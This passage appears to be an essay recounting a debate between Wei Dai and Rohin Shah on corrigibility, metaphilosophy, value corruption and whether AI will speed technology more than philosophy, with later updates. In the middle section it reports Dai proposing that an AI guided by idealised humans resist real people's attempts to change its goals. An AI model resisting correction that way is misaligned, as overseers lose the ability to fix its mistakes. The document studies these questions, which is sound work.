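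Shah at first said that in many circumstances he would trust real people living through something more than idealised people thinking about it from a distance. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it and quickly changed his mind. Christiano and Dai both answered that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgment, and could wait until they were ready. Shah said this made things much clearer and withdrew his objection.

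Christiano mentioned two other difficulties that he thought might be unavoidable. The idealised people might conclude that they were in a simulation and behave differently because of it, or they might ask for what was good for themselves instead of for the real people they were based on.

Shah's draft summary for his newsletter said the AI would ignore real people once they met unfamiliar situations and began to contradict each other a lot. He changed it after Dai objected that this was too late, because everyone might be corrupted in the same direction and agree perfectly. Dai said the AI should start working out what the idealised people would say as soon as it could. Until then, it should protect itself from the real people and resist any attempt by them to change its ultimate goal.

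The main drawback of this approach is that if the designers describe the idealised humans badly, the AI will resist when they try to correct it, just as it would resist people whose values had been corrupted. A corrigible AI, by contrast, lets people correct its mistakes but has no protection against theirs. Dai had said that corrigibility is in some ways "opposed to safety". Christiano thought that this depended on whom the AI defers to, and that an idealised person might be a better choice than a real one. Dai asked whether Christiano's method could produce an AI that was corrigible to an idealised human, and Christiano said yes but didn't explain how. The designers would still have to describe that person correctly.

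In February Shah asked whether Dai's arguments against relying on corrigible AI applied equally to the alternatives. Dai thought they didn't, because an AI that understood metaphilosophy or used the hybrid approach could repair the damage to its users afterwards. Shah then asked why the overseers and a corrigible AI couldn't adopt the hybrid approach together later, when it should be easier. Dai answered that any corruption before the switch probably wouldn't be undone, and that the approach might involve hard philosophical problems of its own, so researchers should start work on it as early as possible. Shah thought this depended on whether a corrigible AI could help people with hard philosophy.

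## Whether the philosophical work must be done before powerful AI

Some problems must be solved eventually but aren't urgent. In November 2018 Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to deal with the dangers Dai described, and he expected the solutions to come mostly from changing what people do with AI. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't apply to Shah's own field. He argued that if people could coordinate well enough to hold back technologies that would corrupt them, they could presumably also delay AI until someone had solved the motivation problem, so that problem wouldn't be urgent either.

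Shah gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, AI development was already under way, so stopping it would mean interfering with something people were doing. But nobody had settled what powerful AI should be used for, so there were no established norms to fight, and he expected the public to be especially cautious about anything new. Second, he thought people accept limits more easily if they will only be bound by them later. Someone about to get a hovercar may not mind waiting for a trip to Mars, and a society that expects a four-hour working day might agree to put off full automation.

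Dai pointed out that AI had once been new too, and that an agreement not to develop it would once have bound only people's future selves. He asked whether researchers back then should have expected such an agreement, and whether the lack of one was just bad luck. The comparison weakens both of Shah's reasons, although the lack of a ban is weaker evidence when few people sought one than when many tried and failed. Shah didn't put much weight on the reasons. He had started with an intuition and looked for what might lie behind it. He said that half an hour's conversation could easily show that his reasons were wrong, but that he would be a little surprised if it changed the intuition.

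He gave a better reason for expecting caution in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. As he summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter, a developer who races ahead gains slightly more power over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction, so racing is a bad trade for every developer. He would worry more if the risk were real but people disagreed about whether it existed. Value corruption looks like such a case, because people whose values have changed may see nothing wrong, whereas everyone can agree that extinction is bad. Someone like Alice also gains by changing Bob's values.

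Dai thought coordination would most likely fail, so he wanted researchers to look for technical solutions as well. He thought it would be useful even to learn that these were too hard, because policymakers would be unlikely to accept very costly restrictions unless somebody had tried the alternatives and could show that they didn't work. Building a movement to persuade policymakers would also take a long time, so Dai saw reason to hurry even if the solution turned out to be social. He thought existing alignment researchers were the most likely people to start. Shah agreed that it was important to find out how hard the problems were. Some of Shah's optimism came from conversations with strategy researchers at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Dai asked whether any of their results had been written down.

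### Two different questions

Shah suspected that he had been talking about "getting AIs to do what we want" while Dai had been talking about "making the future go well". When Shah called motivation the urgent part, he wasn't comparing it with Dai's problems, which he thought of as strategy. Dai asked him to make this clear in future so that he wouldn't discourage people who might want to work on those problems, and Shah agreed. Shah thought they still disagreed about how important the problems were, but less than it seemed, because he was quite uncertain himself.

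Shah also thought the problems came from progress in general and that AI only made them worse. He took this as a weak reason to expect solutions from outside AI. Dai couldn't see why, and asked for an analogy in which this kind of reasoning worked better. The source of a problem is a poor guide to who can fix it. Engineers, for example, did a great deal to stop cholera by building sewers, though they hadn't caused it.

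Dai also singled out AI because he thought a technology that made people smarter would probably speed up moral and technical thinking about equally, while AI was more likely to speed up technology alone. Shah agreed. Dai added that AI researchers and companies may have a moral responsibility to deal with problems they create, whether by technical work, by persuading policymakers or by paying others to work on them. Shah checked that this wasn't meant as an argument about what he personally should do, then said it seemed true.

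In February 2019 Shah asked how Dai would feel about the future if AI didn't exist but other technology still advanced. Dai thought philosophy would have a better chance of keeping up, though he would still be quite concerned. Dai's case for urgency therefore depends heavily on whether AI would help philosophy less than it helps everything else.

### Whether AI could solve metaphilosophy

Shah hoped that overseers and a corrigible AI could work on metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people haven't made much progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much either, especially compared with how much it will speed up technology.

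Shah saw two ways to read this. The first was that AI won't be able to help if metaphilosophy is hard. Shah answered that this would be true whether or not anyone worked on it beforehand, so it couldn't be a reason to start early. But if AI can't speed up the work, slow human work on philosophy would need a head start to be finished by the time it's needed.

Or Dai might mean that AI won't be able to help if people haven't tried to solve metaphilosophy themselves. Shah thought this was false and saw no arguments for it. The best he could think of was that an AI might conclude from people's neglect that they didn't care about the subject. But people could tell it that they did care, and that other problems had been more urgent.

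Dai later asked how anyone who hadn't solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was really helping them with philosophy or leading them astray. This question gives the second reading more support. Someone who can't read music can still hear a pianist's wrong notes, but a false moral argument may sound exactly like a true one. Working on metaphilosophy beforehand could at least help people judge the AI's answers.

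Another commenter, greylag, was more hopeful and thought AI might make hard philosophical problems much easier. He mentioned Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played each other at a game of cooperation and betrayal, and Daniel Dennett's use of the simple computer world Life to think about free will. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that these hadn't made anything easier and had only made what was already there apparent to more people.

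### What AI would learn from

Shah knew that people are better at technology than at philosophy, and he expected the same of AI, but he doubted that AI would widen the gap. He reasoned that philosophy might have more room to improve, because people are only just capable of it, while even some animals can manage a little technology. He called the intuitions behind this argument "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

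Dai gave two reasons for expecting the opposite. First, the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning seemed risky to him, and nobody had proposed a better one, so people would have to accept either the risk or slower philosophy. Second, designers might neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability. Far more money already went into technology than into philosophy, and he expected AI companies to divide their spending in much the same way.

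Shah agreed that the method Dai had in mind wouldn't work, but he thought most technology would be hard to automate too. Scientific experiments happen in the real world and produce little data, while much philosophical writing is freely available online. He admitted this was a "just-so story". His main reason was that developers seemed likely to produce AI in roughly the way that humans came about. He had in mind systems such as GPT-2, an early language model, and AlphaStar, which learned to play a complicated strategy game. He therefore expected AI to have a similar range of abilities to people, and to affect technology and philosophy in much the same way.

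Dai answered that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as works of philosophy. More importantly, he argued, scientists can check their ideas against experiments, simulations and events in the world. Even a few such checks make it much harder for research to go badly wrong unnoticed, so developers can safely push AI much harder in science than in philosophy, which has no similar checks.

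Mathematics fits Dai's point well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. But an AI's success with such proofs doesn't measure how good it is at philosophy.

Shah agreed that difficulty in checking answers would matter if AI worked on a subject directly. But he thought there was too little data for that, and that AI would probably have to build on human reasoning, as in Christiano's method. In that case, this difficulty would be a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, but it wouldn't clearly show that AI would favour technology. He also thought that having more scientific papers only continued the existing imbalance.

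### A wider gap or a worse ratio

Shah noticed that he might have conflated the claim that technology will advance faster than philosophy with the claim that the gap between them will grow faster than it would have without AI. He had probably agreed with the second claim before but was no longer sure of it, and he didn't know whether he had changed his mind or overlooked a contradiction.

The second claim can mean two things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that technology advances by 10 units a year and philosophy by 1, and AI then speeds both up tenfold. The yearly gap grows from 9 units to 90, but technology is still ten times as fast as philosophy. The last two rows of the table show what happens if AI speeds up philosophy less or more than technology.

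| Illustration | Technology per year | Philosophy per year | Yearly gap | Philosophy done by the time technology advances 100 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| AI speeds up both tenfold | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Technology tenfold, philosophy fivefold | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Technology tenfold, philosophy twentyfold | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The yearly gap matters for Dai's worry that inventions will arrive faster than people can learn to handle them. Some of that learning takes a fixed amount of time. For example, parents need years to see how a new technology has affected their children, and countries hold elections only every few years. On this view, AI makes the problem worse even if it speeds up philosophy and technology equally, and perhaps even if it helps philosophy more.

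The ratio matters if the question is how much philosophy people will have done when they reach some dangerous technology, such as the means to colonise space. If AI speeds up philosophy and technology equally, people reach that point sooner but have done the same amount of philosophy. To show that AI makes this problem worse, Dai needs evidence that it helps technology more than philosophy, which he means his arguments about checking and customers to provide. Shah's prediction that AI will have a human-like range of abilities is also about the ratio. If Shah is right, he has answered Dai on this question but not on the first.

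### How the 2019 thread ended

Dai agreed that things might turn out well if AI developed human-like abilities. People had become able to do philosophy for some mysterious reason, and AI might become able to for the same reason. But relying on this seemed risky to him, because if the assumption proved false once AI had reached human level, nobody would have a good alternative. Shah called this "a strong argument for your position".

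Shah was still optimistic, but by then he had removed his optimism from the planned newsletter opinion because he didn't have good arguments for it. One argument he offered was that, over the past few centuries, better philosophy seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had put people in situations they couldn't handle. But he immediately acknowledged that if technology had corrupted our ancestors' values, we would have inherited them and would probably approve of the result.

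They disagreed less about what other people should do. Dai didn't object to work on corrigibility, only to endorsing it so strongly that others wouldn't look closely at the alternatives. Shah found this reasonable even given his own beliefs, though he would have made a different choice himself. He also wasn't strongly against people working on metaphilosophy.

Shah's review of alignment research from 2018 and 2019, published in January 2020, linked to Dai's post. That winter the Alignment Newsletter also carried his summary of the August interview. In the interview he had estimated a chance of around 90 per cent that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future. The research group AI Impacts described the estimate more narrowly, as the chance that AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people. A world in which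 everyone survives with corrupted values would count as a success by that measure, so the figure is of little use in judging Dai's problem. In the same interview Shah again relied on later AI to do the hardest work, proposing to leave the alignment of much more powerful systems to AIs about ten times as intelligent as people.

### Dai's case for a long pause

Dai has since become more doubtful about the work that Shah considered urgent. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. He assumes that leaders probably won't release an AI while they can see serious unsolved problems. Solving a legible problem therefore leaves less time before release to work on the illegible ones, so it may do more harm than good. Making an illegible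 problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders will then have a reason to wait.

The idea came to him when he tried to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised he had really wanted them to work on the neglected problems.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait for any problem, however clear, to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but if there are few such problems, solving them won't bring AI much closer, and explaining the other problems to leaders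 won't delay it much.

Another commenter revived something close to Shah's old position, that people could leave most philosophical problems until they had a corrigible AI. But the commenter then saw that anyone who could correct the AI's mistakes could also make it replace right answers with wrong ones.

In the same discussion Dai wrote that humanity "clearly shouldn't be attempting an AI transition now". He wanted people to stop AI development, look patiently for important considerations they had missed, and go ahead only once they seemed to have found them all. Elsewhere he wrote that without a pause of perhaps several decades, at least one serious risk other than an AI takeover would likely remain unsolved. Making AI better at philosophy was his second choice. He thought this was technically difficult, and he also feared that developers would find it much easier to make an AI seem good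 at philosophy than to make it actually good at it. In early 2026 he again said he was pessimistic about AI safety and wanted AI development paused or stopped.

### Shah at Google DeepMind

Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind. In 2026 he disputed the common claim that every AI company plans to have AI do its alignment research, at least as it applies to his own company. He compared using AI for research with hiring. A manager wants the most capable people available, even if they are more capable than he is, and it would be misleading to describe his whole plan as hiring people to do the work. But a manager may hire someone whose work looks good only because the manager can't judge it. Shah considers this risk more severe with AI, though he doesn't think it changes the basic approach. In 2019 Dai had raised the same risk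 about philosophy, where even an experienced manager may not know what good work looks like.

In June 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a long interview with Shah, which Robert Wiblin had recorded on 4 December 2025. Shah doesn't mention metaphilosophy or Dai in it. The most closely related topic he discusses is anthropics, the study of what people can infer from existing as the particular observers they are. He says that even a perfectly aligned AI would probably reach different beliefs from a person on such questions, and that this should affect whether people leave the research to AI. He therefore accepts that alignment may not be enough to make AI a safe substitute for human thought on at least one philosophical subject, but he thinks people should deal with such problems as they come up.

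Shah also makes an argument about governance that resembles Dai's about philosophy. He says alignment research is very similar to capabilities research, so an AI that speeds up one should be able to speed up the other. Governance requires quite different skills, and governments may not want to use AI for it, so it could fall behind. Helping governance keep up is one of the two things he would consider if he had to change careers. Philosophy also requires different skills from machine learning, so the same reasoning gives some support to Dai's side of the 2019 argument.

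When 80,000 Hours asked Shah why he didn't put more effort into slowing AI down, he said the main obstacle to a global pause was disagreement about whether AI would take over the world. He wanted better evidence on that question, although he expected it to show that a takeover was unlikely. For Dai, reassuring evidence could make a pause harder to get without removing the need for one, because the philosophical problems would remain.

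Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves to future work new risks from superintelligence and changes in an AI's goals over time. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team often plans between three months and five years ahead, because nobody can foresee every problem that a superintelligence might bring. That works for problems that people can solve within a few years of noticing them, but Dai had guessed that philosophical problems would probably take at least a century.
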